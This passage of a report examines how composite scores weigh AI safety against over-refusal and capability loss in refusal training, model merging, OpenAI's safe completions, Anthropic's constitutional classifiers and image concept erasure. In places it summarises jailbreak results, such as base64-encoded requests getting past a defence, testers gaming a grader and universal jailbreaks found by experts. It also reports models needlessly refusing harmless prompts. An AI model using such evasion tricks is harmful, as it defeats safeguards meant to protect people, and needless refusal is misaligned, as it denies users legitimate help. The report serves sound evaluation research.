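| CB | 7.5 | 45.2 | 26.4 | 11.3 |
| The paper's own method | 8.6 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 10.3 |

RB cut attack success to 5.46% but raised over-refusal to 75.96%. The average of these two rates, 40.71, is worse than the undefended model's 27.01, because RB stopped about 8 more attacks per 100 but refused about 36 more harmless prompts per 100. RB scores better than the undefended model only if attack success gets more than 81% of the weight in the average.

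Zhang and colleagues use equal weights but recommend putting 70% to 90% on safety for high-risk uses such as healthcare. On Mistral-7B, their own method scores best with equal weights but loses first place when the safety weight reaches about 84%. At 90% it is fifth and NPO is first, so a hospital following the recommendation could choose a model that refuses 68% of the harmless prompts.

These harmless prompts are atypical, however, because they come from three test sets whose prompts were written to look harmful. The undefended Llama model already refuses 65% of the prompts in one of them. RB's 76% is therefore a good measure of how badly it handles borderline requests, but we can't reliably use that figure to predict how it would perform in daily use.

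The attack figure is an average of nine tests, and it hides a failure that matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. RB reduced the success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 16.7% to 1.7%. But the success rate rose from 14.6% to 25.4% for requests encoded in base64, a simple way of writing text as a string of letters and digits.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest why reducing one error tends to increase the other. They trained a probe to distinguish malicious requests from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity, then applied it to harmless requests that models often refuse. The probe tended to classify these as malicious. If the model represents malicious requests and these harmless ones similarly, training it to refuse the former will also affect how it responds to the latter.

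### A safety component that changed the winner

Model merging blends the weights of several specialised models into one. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) presents a way to choose the proportions and compares methods by their average score on instruction following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety. Safety is scored as the share of harmful prompts refused, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score.

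The researchers recognised this weakness and also tested the merged models on 940 harmless prompts. They then recalculated the average twice, once with the balanced score as the safety component and once without one. These are the results for three of the 11 methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Original average | With balanced score | Without safety |
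|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 75.6% | 16.3% | 47.3 (1st) | 48.1 (2nd) | 40.2 (3rd) |
| Evolutionary merging | 52.6% | 3.3% | 45.7 (3rd) | 50.1 (1st) | 44.0 (1st) |
| GP-BO | 48.4% | 5.0% | 42.8 (5th) | 47.5 (4th) | 41.4 (2nd) |

SLIM has a higher balanced score than evolutionary merging, 79.6 against 74.6, but loses first place in the five-part average when that score replaces the original one. This is partly because SLIM refuses more harmless prompts and partly because the balanced score halves the weight of harmful refusals. SLIM refuses 23 points more of the harmful prompts, which added 4.6 points to its lead in the original average but adds only 2.3 in the new one. Its lower scores on the other four tests subtract 3.0 points, so it would have lost the lead even if it had refused no more harmless prompts than evolutionary merging. Its extra refusals of harmless prompts subtract another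 1.3 points.

Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones would correct the balanced score for chance and restore the full weight of refusing harmful requests. Evolutionary merging would still lead, by about one point. The winner therefore does change, but a reader could easily attribute all of the change to over-refusal.

The original average also hides poor translation. SLIM scores 18 points below GP-BO on translation but 27 points above it on safety. SLIM had set its proportions to maximise the same kind of average, and gave the safety specialist 30% of the blend. Jeong and colleagues calculate that SLIM would have left the safety specialist out if safety had counted half as much. The weights in a composite score can therefore determine what developers build as well as how they rank it.

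The comparison between the two leading methods is uneven because evolutionary merging needed 200 rounds of testing and SLIM needed 36. Among the methods with 36 rounds, SLIM stays first with the balanced score and falls behind GP-BO only when safety is left out. On the other model, Gemma-2-9B, SLIM ranks fourth, fourth and third under the three versions. Jeong and colleagues disclose that they added the over-refusal test after seeing the results without safety.

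### Whether safer models refuse more

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between harmful compliance and over-refusal across 21 models (r = −0.032), which suggests that neither rate can be inferred from the other and that both need to be reported. For example, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B each refused less than 0.3% of the benign prompts in a test called OR-Bench, but the DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the toxic prompts and the Qwen model to none.

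The correlation is fragile because it depends on one model, Airavata, which refused 40.7% of the benign prompts. No other model refused more than about 11%. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.40. Ranking all 21 models on each error and correlating the ranks gives about −0.3. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. Stricter models may well have a moderate tendency to give fewer unsafe answers, but even a correlation of −0.40 would account for only about 16% of the variation between models.

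The choice of test matters too. XSTest includes safe prompts such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Airavata refused fewer than 2% of these safe prompts, so it wouldn't stand out on that test.

Harmful compliance is also harder to measure than over-refusal. Two AI judges classified the answers. Their over-refusal rates agreed almost perfectly across models and tests (r = 0.990), but their harmful compliance rates agreed poorly (r = 0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B on a test of hate speech, one judge rated 0.11% of answers unsafe and the other 1.12%. Most disagreements concerned answers that gave partial help or began with a warning. One of the researchers checked 50 disagreements by hand and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. These counts can't both be right, because the researcher could agree with only one judge in each case and the total should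 be at most 50. A score that weights the two rates equally therefore combines a fairly reliable measurement with a much less reliable one.

Each rate also varies with the group of people a prompt mentions. Airavata's harmful compliance on the hate speech test was 4.2% overall, but 9.0% for prompts about mental disability. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the benign prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A harmless prompt of this kind might come from someone who is proud of their heritage.

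In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured both harmful answers and needless refusals as they made a single model stricter. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda, but still answer factual questions about politics. The strictest version gave unsafe answers to 0.14% of prompts in three broader tests of harm, down from 26.26%. But it refused 74% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, up from 2%. If every answer in the harm tests that isn't unsafe counts as a refusal, the balanced score falls from about 86 to 63.

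The researchers then reduced over-refusal by changing the training data. They wrote pairs of requests on the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, and tested a version trained with such pairs on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. In another comparison, training on the model's own answers to harmless requests worked better than training on a different model's answers, and reduced over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%. A given training recipe thus involves a trade-off, but a better recipe can make it much smaller. López-Ávila and colleagues report both error rates together for this reason.

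### The weight hidden in the balanced score

The balanced score gives one percentage point of harmful requests the same weight as one percentage point of harmless ones. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, so a percentage point of them covers far more requests, even though equal weighting looks fair in a test with similar numbers of each.

Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Model A refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and 1%.

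| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 1,000) | 950 | 850 |
| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 150 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 999,000) | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Balanced score | 95 | 92 |

Model A has the higher balanced score. It stops 100 more harmful answers than model B but also makes 39,960 more needless refusals, or about 400 for each additional harmful answer it stops. A is therefore the better choice only if a harmful answer is at least about 400 times as bad as a needless refusal.

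The score itself implies an even higher ratio. One percentage point is 10 harmful requests or 9,990 harmless ones, so one harmful answer counts as much as 999 needless refusals. Both ratios change with the share of requests that are harmful, but the scores stay at 95 and 92.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Needless refusals per harmful answer that A stops | Ratio implied by the balanced score |
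|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 9 |
| 1% | 40 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 9,999 |

A ratio of 400 may be far too low for an answer that supplies a missing step in making a pathogen and far too high for a crude joke. A company that receives several kinds of harmful request would therefore need a different ratio for each. The balanced score doesn't reflect any judgement about how bad each harm is, and its implied ratio changes with the traffic even when people's values stay the same.

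Other formulas don't avoid the problem. If every mistake counts equally, A makes 50,000 and B makes 10,140, but a model that refuses nothing scores better than both because it makes only 1,000. A has a higher F1 than B (0.95 to 0.91) when a test contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but a lower one (0.04 to 0.14) in this traffic.

The calculation counts requests rather than people, and a determined attacker will try again. If attackers each tried three times, and every attempt had the same independent chance of refusal, model A would refuse all three attempts for 86% of them and model B for only 61%. The gap between the models would grow from 10 points to about 24, which favors A in a way the balanced score doesn't reflect. People with harmless requests also rephrase and try again, so some needless refusals delay them by only a few seconds.

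By the same arithmetic, if harmful requests made up 0.1% of traffic, SLIM would stop about 230 more harmful answers per million requests than evolutionary merging, the other leading merging method. It would also produce about 130,000 more needless refusals, or 565 for each extra harmful answer stopped. This probably overstates the number of needless refusals, because nearly half of the harmless test prompts imitate the style of an attack, and SLIM refused 21.5% of those but 11.5% of the plainer ones.

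### Safe completions: who is in the comparison?

Yuan and colleagues describe safe completions, OpenAI's successor to refusal training. The reward for each answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the content policy scores 0 for safety, and a borderline one scores somewhere in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the problem and suggesting a safe alternative. A bare refusal is safe but earns little reward because it is unhelpful.

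Multiplying each answer's helpfulness and safety scores before averaging is stricter than multiplying the two averages. Suppose half of a model's answers are helpful but unsafe, and the other half are safe but useless. Average helpfulness and average safety are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but the average of the separate products is zero because no answer is both helpful and safe.

However, the product sets no minimum for safety, so a mild violation can still raise an answer's score if it makes the answer much more useful. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6 scores 0.54, more than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5.

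Yuan and colleagues report safety and helpfulness separately. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, collected four answers per prompt from each model, and had another model grade them. They split the results by whether the user's intent seemed benign, malicious or unclear. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, an older model with refusal training, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on those with malicious intent.

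Helpfulness is rated from 1 to 4 and averaged over only the answers graded as safe, so that unsafe answers get no credit for being helpful. But this means each model is judged on a different set of answers, and making a model safer changes the set. Suppose a model gives eight safe answers rated 3 and two unsafe ones, so its average helpfulness is 3.0. If training turns the two unsafe answers into bare refusals, which are rated 1, the average falls to 2.6, although the model has become safer and none of its safe answers has got worse. Trials that measure walking distance only among survivors have the same problem.

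In OpenAI's results, this effect probably worked against GPT-5, because it had more safe answers and the additional ones were likely to be cautious. The effect also can't explain much of the gain in a second comparison, between two models that differed only in their safety training, because both were about equally safe on malicious prompts. The model trained with safe completions scored more than a full point higher on helpfulness. However, the scale rates a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point by adding safety advice to its refusals, without helping more with the request itself.

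Human reviewers provided a check that includes the unsafe answers. They compared answers from GPT-5 and o3 to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote which. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%, with the rest tied, and judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, but the two matched models gave similar results (53% against 30% for helpfulness, and 90% against 87% for safety).

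Yuan and colleagues also graded how serious the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages count only unsafe answers. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so the drop in seriously harmful answers was larger than the percentages suggest. The paper's appendix gives severity for all answers, which is a better basis for comparison.

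Leaving answers out can have a much larger effect when refusals are common. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well Claude models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. Without the refusals, the detection rate for Sonnet 5 covers only about one toxin in six. Counting refusals as detections changes the rate by an order of magnitude, but that isn't satisfactory either, because a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised the toxin.

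Other researchers have since taken up the idea behind safe completions. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

### Constitutional classifiers: separate numbers from different systems

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that monitor a chatbot's conversations and block harmful ones. Developers train them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the aim as stopping universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably extract detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

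The paper doesn't combine its results into a single score. Its summary gives the result of attacks by human testers, a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals of ordinary traffic, and a 23.7% increase in computation. A company can decide for itself how to weigh these results against each other, but they don't all describe the same system.

| System | Test of harm | Result | Ordinary traffic refused |
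|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all four weapon types | Human testers, more than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% |
| Improved version, all four weapon types | Sample of the testers' prompts | Fewer successes than the prototype's 0.5% | About 1.74% |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | Automated attacks | Under 5% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

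The strongest evidence of safety comes from a prototype that refused 44% of all traffic, while the low refusal rate comes from an improved version that human testers never attacked. Sharma and colleagues report the 44% in the body of the paper and call it impractical. They also caution that the testers' old prompts may not represent attacks aimed at the improved version. Someone who reads only the summary could still assume that one system withstood 3,000 hours of attacks with hardly any extra refusals.

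The 0.38 points come from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so they represent about 19 additional refusals. An average over all traffic is also a poor measure for the people most likely to be affected. The increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would probably get more needless refusals than someone asking for a recipe.

Sharma and colleagues fixed limits on false positives, such as an increase of no more than 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, and chose the system thresholds that blocked the most attacks within those limits. They did not weigh false positives against missed attacks. The limits work like a minimum requirement for retained capability, and they make the acceptable level of false positives explicit.

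Their measure of harm is a proxy with known faults. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of details that an unrestricted model would give. The most successful testers often exploited the grader by asking for very long answers, which scored higher because of their length, or by rewording the question until it was almost innocent. These answers were often less useful to an attacker than their scores implied, so in this respect the test probably overstated the danger.

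*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which reads each answer together with the prompt. It runs a light first check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one on suspicious conversations. Again the paper reports each result separately. The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used less than a fortieth of the compute of a simpler design in the same paper. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours across the systems in the study, and none found a universal jailbreak that made the final system give answers as detailed as an undefended model's.

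The 0.05% comes from a trial in which the classifiers ran on real traffic without blocking it. It includes any conversations that deserved flagging, so needless refusals number at most 500 per million requests. Model B in the example above, the more lenient of the two, refuses 9,990 harmless requests per million. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because they cover only one narrow field and the chatbot also refuses some requests itself.

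Numbers reported separately can still be uncertain. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and two in 226,000 attempts on a design that reads prompt and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues present this as a reduction of more than half in the rate. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four in the newer one, so the difference could easily be luck. They found five in 569,000 attempts on a two-stage version that costs less to run, which makes a real improvement more likely. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

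A count of successful attacks also leaves out how much capability an attacker gets. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions using two jailbreak methods, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second. After correcting for guessing on these four-option questions, the model kept about 15% of its ability under the first attack and about half under the second. Someone trying to build a weapon would therefore get little help using the first attack, but could still get substantial help using the second.

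## Concept erasure in image generators

Researchers test whether an image generator has lost a concept by prompting it for that concept hundreds of times and running a classifier on the images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the erasure success rate as the share of images in which the classifier still finds the concept, although this means a lower rate is better. Other papers use nearly the same name for the share of images without the concept.

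Evaluators check the model's remaining abilities in two ways. They prompt the model for concepts that should have survived and run a classifier on those images too. They also generate images from everyday captions, usually from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and calculate two scores. The CLIP score measures the similarity between an image and its prompt using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and higher is better. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much the visual features of a set of generated images differ from those of a reference set, and lower is better.

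### The field's harmonic mean

Two papers brought the harmonic mean into this field at about the same time. *Receler* (2023) first appeared in November 2023 and *MACE* (2024) in March 2024. The Receler team revised their paper in July 2024, so it isn't certain which of the two used the score first. (MACE is short for mass concept erasure here and has nothing to do with the cardiac endpoint.) The simplest version is

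H = 2 / (1/(1 − E) + 1/S)

where E is the share of images in which the classifier still finds the erased concept, and S is the accuracy on concepts that should remain, known as specificity.

*MACE* uses this version for celebrities. For objects, it adds a third part, the share of images without the object when the prompt uses a synonym. *Receler* has a similar third part for prompts that paraphrase the object, such as describing a stealth bomber over a desert instead of using the word "airplane". *Semantic Surgery* (2025) still scores methods on three parts.

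The third part of the score, which tests synonyms, can change which method ranks higher. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps MACE's symbol for the object score but leaves out the synonyms. On that version, the method UCE scores 97.1 for erasing "automobile" and MACE scores 94.1. On the original version, UCE scores only 82.1, compared with 91.2 for MACE, because UCE still produced a car in 37% of the images when the prompt used a synonym.

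The two-part score weights concept removal and retention of other concepts equally. A method that leaves the concept in 30% of images and harms nothing else scores 2 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.7, or 0.82, as does a method that removes the concept completely but ruins 30% of the images of other concepts.

These two results are rarely equally bad. For a school that wants nudity erased, a 30% failure rate is unacceptable, and the school would probably accept many spoiled pictures to avoid it. A design studio that has to remove a cartoon character could accept an occasional leftover, but not a tool that gets three in ten other pictures wrong. By the same arithmetic as for refusals, if one prompt in 1,000 asks for the erased concept, giving the two results equal scores means counting one leftover image as being as bad as 999 ruined ones.

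The two errors come closest to being equally bad in a narrow tool, such as a catalogue generator that has to stop drawing a discontinued product. For them to be equally bad, users would have to request that product about as often as all the others combined, and a picture of it would have to do no more harm than a wrong picture.

### Everything erased

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, CeFlune, with 15 others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used each method to erase nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a freshwater fish), one at a time. They tested removal with 200 prompts per concept and general ability with 200 MS-COCO captions.

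The SAeUron method erased 100% of the targets, but the model's CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 14.07. CeFlune erased 96.83% and kept a CLIP score of 24.57. The researchers report erasure and CLIP score separately. The last two columns of the table show what their harmonic mean would be, first with the CLIP score as a fraction of the original model's, and then with a CLIP score of 14 counted as zero.

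| Method | Erased | CLIP score | Harmonic mean, CLIP from 0 | Harmonic mean, CLIP from 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 96.33% | 24.74 | 0.962 | 0.938 |
| CeFlune | 96.83% | 24.57 | 0.961 | 0.933 |
| AdvUnlearn | 93.50% | 25.25 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| CPE | 82.42% | 25.82 | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| SAeUron | 100.00% | 14.07 | 0.707 | 0.01 |
| FMN | 44.58% | 25.67 | 0.616 | 0.615 |

The second version is fairer because a CLIP score of about 14 seems to mean that a picture is almost unrelated to its prompt. In another of the paper's tests, SAeUron's images still scored 14.87 even though the classifier found none of the requested objects in them. When CLIP scores are counted from zero, the ruined model appears to keep 55% of its capability and ranks above FMN, which did little damage but also erased little. The correction also moves AdvUnlearn from third place to first. Li, Liu and colleagues ran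 the rival methods themselves, so the settings they chose may partly explain SAeUron's collapse.

The removal figures don't start at zero either, because the classifiers missed the target in 14% of the unedited model's images on average, and in 32% of its images of tench. FMN scored 26% for nudity, practically the same as the unedited model's 25%.

*HyperErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports another case in which a method removed all detected nudity but badly damaged the model. The researchers used ESD, an established method, to erase 14 concepts one after another, starting with nudity. On a standard set of risky prompts, a detector then found no exposed body parts, compared with 621 for the unedited model. But FID had worsened from 17.84 to 198.93, and the CLIP score from 31.08 to 17.28. When the researchers' own method erased the concepts in the same order, FID was 17.64, but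 the detector found 666 exposed body parts, more than for the unedited model. ESD would therefore look excellent if only erasure were reported, as would the researchers' method if only preservation were.

FID also varies between papers for reasons unrelated to erasure. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.04 in *MACE* and 17.84 in *HyperErase*. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) points out that researchers have no common standard for sampling MS-COCO. It uses 480 captions for some concepts and 10,000 for nudity, whereas *MACE* uses 30,000. Smaller samples tend to raise FID, so a composite score that includes FID would depend partly on the sample size.

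### What counts as "the rest"

Almost any test would detect damage as severe as SAeUron's, but evaluators will find milder damage only if they prompt for images that the erasure is likely to have affected. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) observe that most MS-COCO captions are only weakly related to the erased concept, so they also tested objects that resemble it or appear in similar settings.

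In the TICoE paper, erasing "gun" with TICoE or with an earlier method, Co-Erasing, gave the same CLIP score on MS-COCO, 0.304. But Co-Erasing lowered the preservation score for cameras from 92.5% to 39.7%, for phones from 98.0% to 53.1%, and for umbrellas from 96.3% to 55.6%, while TICoE lowered these scores by about two points at most. FID would not have revealed the damage either, because another method, UCE, had almost the same FID as Co-Erasing (35.6 and 35.9) but kept cameras at 87.3%.

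Co-Erasing learns from reference pictures as well as words. Li, Xiong and colleagues suggest that it also suppresses shapes and settings that other objects share with guns. They designed this test alongside the method that scores best on it. Judging by the percentages, the test used only about 50 to 60 images per object, but a fall of 53 points for cameras is far too large to be chance.

Li, Liu and colleagues compared related and unrelated concepts directly. They erased Van Gogh's style and then asked for five other artists' styles and for five objects, including an apple and a bicycle. The table shows the share of images in which the classifier no longer found the requested style or object, and the harmonic mean when each group is counted as "the rest".

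| Method | Van Gogh erased | Other artists lost | Objects lost | Harmonic mean with objects | Harmonic mean with artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| CeFlune | 100% | 22.8% | 3.0% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| SLD-max | 97.0% | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| ESD | 90.0% | 37.0% | 0.7% | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| UCE | 43.5% | 12.8% | 1.1% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
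| SAeUron | 100% | 54.6% | 100% | 0 | 0.62 |

When retained capability is measured on objects, SLD-max nearly matches CeFlune. When it is measured on other artists' styles, SLD-max falls well behind both CeFlune and AdvUnlearn. ESD lost no more objects than the unedited model did, but it lost more than a third of the pictures in other artists' styles. Li, Liu and colleagues describe CeFlune's results on related and unrelated concepts as largely intact. This is too favorable for other artists' styles, where CeFlune's losses rose from 6% to 23% and its CLIP score fell from 31.54 to 24.93.

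SAeUron's score of 0.62 with artists comes from a lenient classifier, which counts a style as present if it is among its top ten guesses. SAeUron's pictures passed that test 45% of the time, although their CLIP score of 14.02 suggests that they had almost nothing to do with the prompts. Without a correction for chance, SAeUron scores higher than UCE despite this damage.

### The side-effects benchmark

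Saha and colleagues built their benchmark, SEE, to test both the concepts that erasure should remove and those it should keep. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as vehicles and furniture. Each object has 64 prompts, which name it alone or with any combination of a size, a colour and a material, with three options for each. Erasing "car" should also remove "small red wooden car" but keep "bus". For each of six erasure methods, the researchers generated four images for each of the 5,056 prompts.

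After erasure, the CLIP classifier still detected the target in 23% to 34% of the images that should no longer have shown it, down from 93%. Accuracy on everything else fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Models still drew a red car after "car" was erased, and erasing "red car" harmed "red bus". The damage was generally worst for the concepts closest to the target.

Erasing a whole category hardly worked. After the methods erased "vehicle", prompts for specific kinds of vehicle still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of images.

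These results are much worse than those on simpler tests, and the methods rank differently. The first column of scores below comes from Sun, Yu and colleagues, who erased five common objects and used prompts of the form "a photo of a cat". The scores in the second column come from applying the same two-part formula to Saha and colleagues' figures. Both tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Five simple objects | SEE |
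|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| UCE | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| RECE | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| ESD | 0.85 | 0.60 |

SEE also detects a kind of damage that neither component of the harmonic mean measures. When Saha and colleagues erased "bench" and prompted the model for a wooden bench and a bird, it produced a wooden bird. A classifier that checks only for the two objects would miss this error, because the bench is gone and the bird is present. Across such prompts, the attribute appeared on the wrong object in 35% of the unedited model's images and in 52% to 61% after erasure.

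Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one by one removed it more thoroughly than erasing them all at once, but their chart of this result shows only how often the target still appears. In an experiment by Sun, Zhong and colleagues, erasing 14 concepts in sequence ruined the model, so general damage could explain some of the improvement that Saha and colleagues found.

### Choosing the relatives

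Other tests also found damage to similar concepts. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), erasing "koala" affected pictures of tree kangaroos. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that an edit can still weaken similar concepts even when it is restricted to the part of the picture where the target appears.

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, measured preservation of general content with 5,000 MS-COCO captions, and of close peers with 50 other celebrities or 50 other artistic styles. They conclude that existing methods can preserve general content, but that preserving peers, such as Will Smith when Barack Obama is erased, remains unsolved.

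Testing retention only on closely related concepts isn't enough, though. When Sun, Yu and colleagues erased ten celebrities, a detector still recognised other celebrities in 80% of RECE's pictures, and RECE's harmonic mean was 0.889. But on MS-COCO, its FID was 90.38 and its CLIP score fell from 26.56 to 19.70. Concept ablation, an older method, had a lower harmonic mean of 0.804 but a much better FID of 11.28. The harmonic mean measured retention only on other celebrities, so it didn't reflect RECE's damage to everyday pictures.

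Some methods also take a list of concepts to protect. If the list includes the concepts in the test, the method can do well on those and badly on everything else. Chatthee and colleagues therefore withheld the test concepts from every method.

They tested nudity and commercial characters only on general captions, because no standard set of comparable concepts exists. For nudity, sensible choices might be swimwear, medical illustrations and classical sculpture. A developer could still pick related concepts that a particular method happens to preserve, so they need to choose the concepts before seeing the results.

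### One failure among many concepts

Most comparisons average results over all the concepts a method erased. The table shows the differences between concepts that are lost in the averages for two methods in Li, Liu and colleagues' comparison.

| Concept | CPE, erased | CPE, CLIP score | CeFlune, erased | CeFlune, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 82.0% | 25.84 | 94.0% | 25.83 |
| Van Gogh | 13.0% | 25.77 | 99.0% | 25.40 |
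| Church | 99.5% | 25.83 | 88.0% | 26.19 |
| Garbage truck | 100% | 25.81 | 100% | 25.28 |
| Parachute | 100% | 25.85 | 100% | 19.58 |
| Tench | 100% | 25.84 | 100% | 25.14 |
| Average | 82.42% | 25.82 | 96.83% | 24.57 |

CPE erased the four objects almost perfectly, with no loss in CLIP score, but barely erased Van Gogh's style. Its average makes it look moderately successful on all of them. Someone who wants to remove an object should probably choose CPE over CeFlune, even though CeFlune has the better average for erasure.

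CeFlune has a different failure that can't be seen in its average. Its CLIP score is above 25 for five of the concepts but falls to 19.58 for "parachute". Li, Liu and colleagues also used "parachute" to show how small a part of the model CeFlune needs to change, but they reported the erasure rate for that comparison without the CLIP score.

The harmonic mean does little to reveal poor removal of one object when researchers average its components across objects first. In Sun, Yu and colleagues' tests, a method called SPEED removed cats almost completely but left airplanes in 57.8% of the images that should have had none. SPEED scores 0.59 for "airplane" but 0.872 overall, because the researchers averaged the components over five objects before applying the formula. Averaging the five separate scores would give 0.852. *Receler* has a similar outlier, with an overall score of 83.2 but only 52.3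 for "automobile".

Some concepts are harder to erase than others, so the average also depends on which ones the researchers choose. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found that most methods could remove proper nouns, while common nouns such as "cat" and "dog" were sometimes difficult to erase. A test with many celebrities and few animals would therefore make the same methods look better.

Erasing several concepts at once can also make erasure less effective. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), Mickey Mouse was harder to erase together with other characters than alone. When Li, Liu and colleagues erased five concepts at once with CeFlune, average erasure fell from 96.2% to 83.9%. Most of the drop came from nudity, which fell from 94% to 65%, and churches, which fell from 88% to 67%. A developer concerned mainly with nudity would need the separate figure for it, because the average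 is much higher.

A per-concept table would show such failures. It needs a row for each erased concept, with columns for removal on plain prompts, removal on synonyms, accuracy on named close relatives and accuracy on unrelated concepts. Each figure should appear beside the unedited model's, because a classifier that misses a third of the tench in the unedited model's images makes any method look better at removing tench than it is. The table should also show which concepts the researchers erased together.

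### When a single number helps

For 16 methods and six concepts, those four columns alone would hold 384 results. Readers would struggle to rank the methods from so many numbers, and researchers could emphasise whichever column makes their own method look best. Combining the columns with a formula fixed in advance prevents this selective emphasis. Developers also need a single number if they want a program to choose a method's settings automatically.

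The harmonic mean is particularly useful for identifying methods that erase almost nothing. In *MACE*, FMN and concept ablation had specificities of 96.7% and 98.6%, but the object they were meant to erase still appeared in 97.0% and 98.3% of their images. Their harmonic means of 0.06 and 0.04 correctly rank them at the bottom, although they would be among the best on specificity alone.

Readers can often rule out some methods without deciding how to weight erasure against retained capability. In Li, Liu and colleagues' comparison, ten of the 16 methods have both a lower average erasure rate and a lower CLIP score than some other method, so they are worse on these averages under any weighting. The remaining six include SAeUron, because no method can exceed its 100% average erasure rate, and only a minimum CLIP score would rule it out. They also include CPE, whose failure on Van Gogh is visible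 only in the separate results.

Chatthee and colleagues extend this approach by running methods at several erasure strengths where possible and plotting erasure against preservation. If one method's curve is better at every level of erasure, that method is better regardless of how erasure and preservation are weighted. Where two curves cross, the better method depends on how much of the remaining concept a user can tolerate.

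## Reporting rules, tested against the cases

Medical researchers and regulators have written detailed guidance on reporting composite endpoints. Much of it applies equally to composite scores for AI models. But an AI developer, unlike someone running a clinical trial, can repeat the test a hundred times before publishing, so AI evaluation also needs some rules of its own.

### What trial guidance asks for

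The standard checklist for reports of randomised trials is CONSORT, which Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) updated in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. According to a companion text, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, trialists should define every outcome in advance by stating what they will measure and when, how they will calculate each patient's result, and how they will combine the results of a group. They have to describe each component of a composite outcome as a secondary outcome, and report any later change to an outcome with its date and reason. A 2022 extension, CONSORT-Outcomes, calls for results on all components of a composite.

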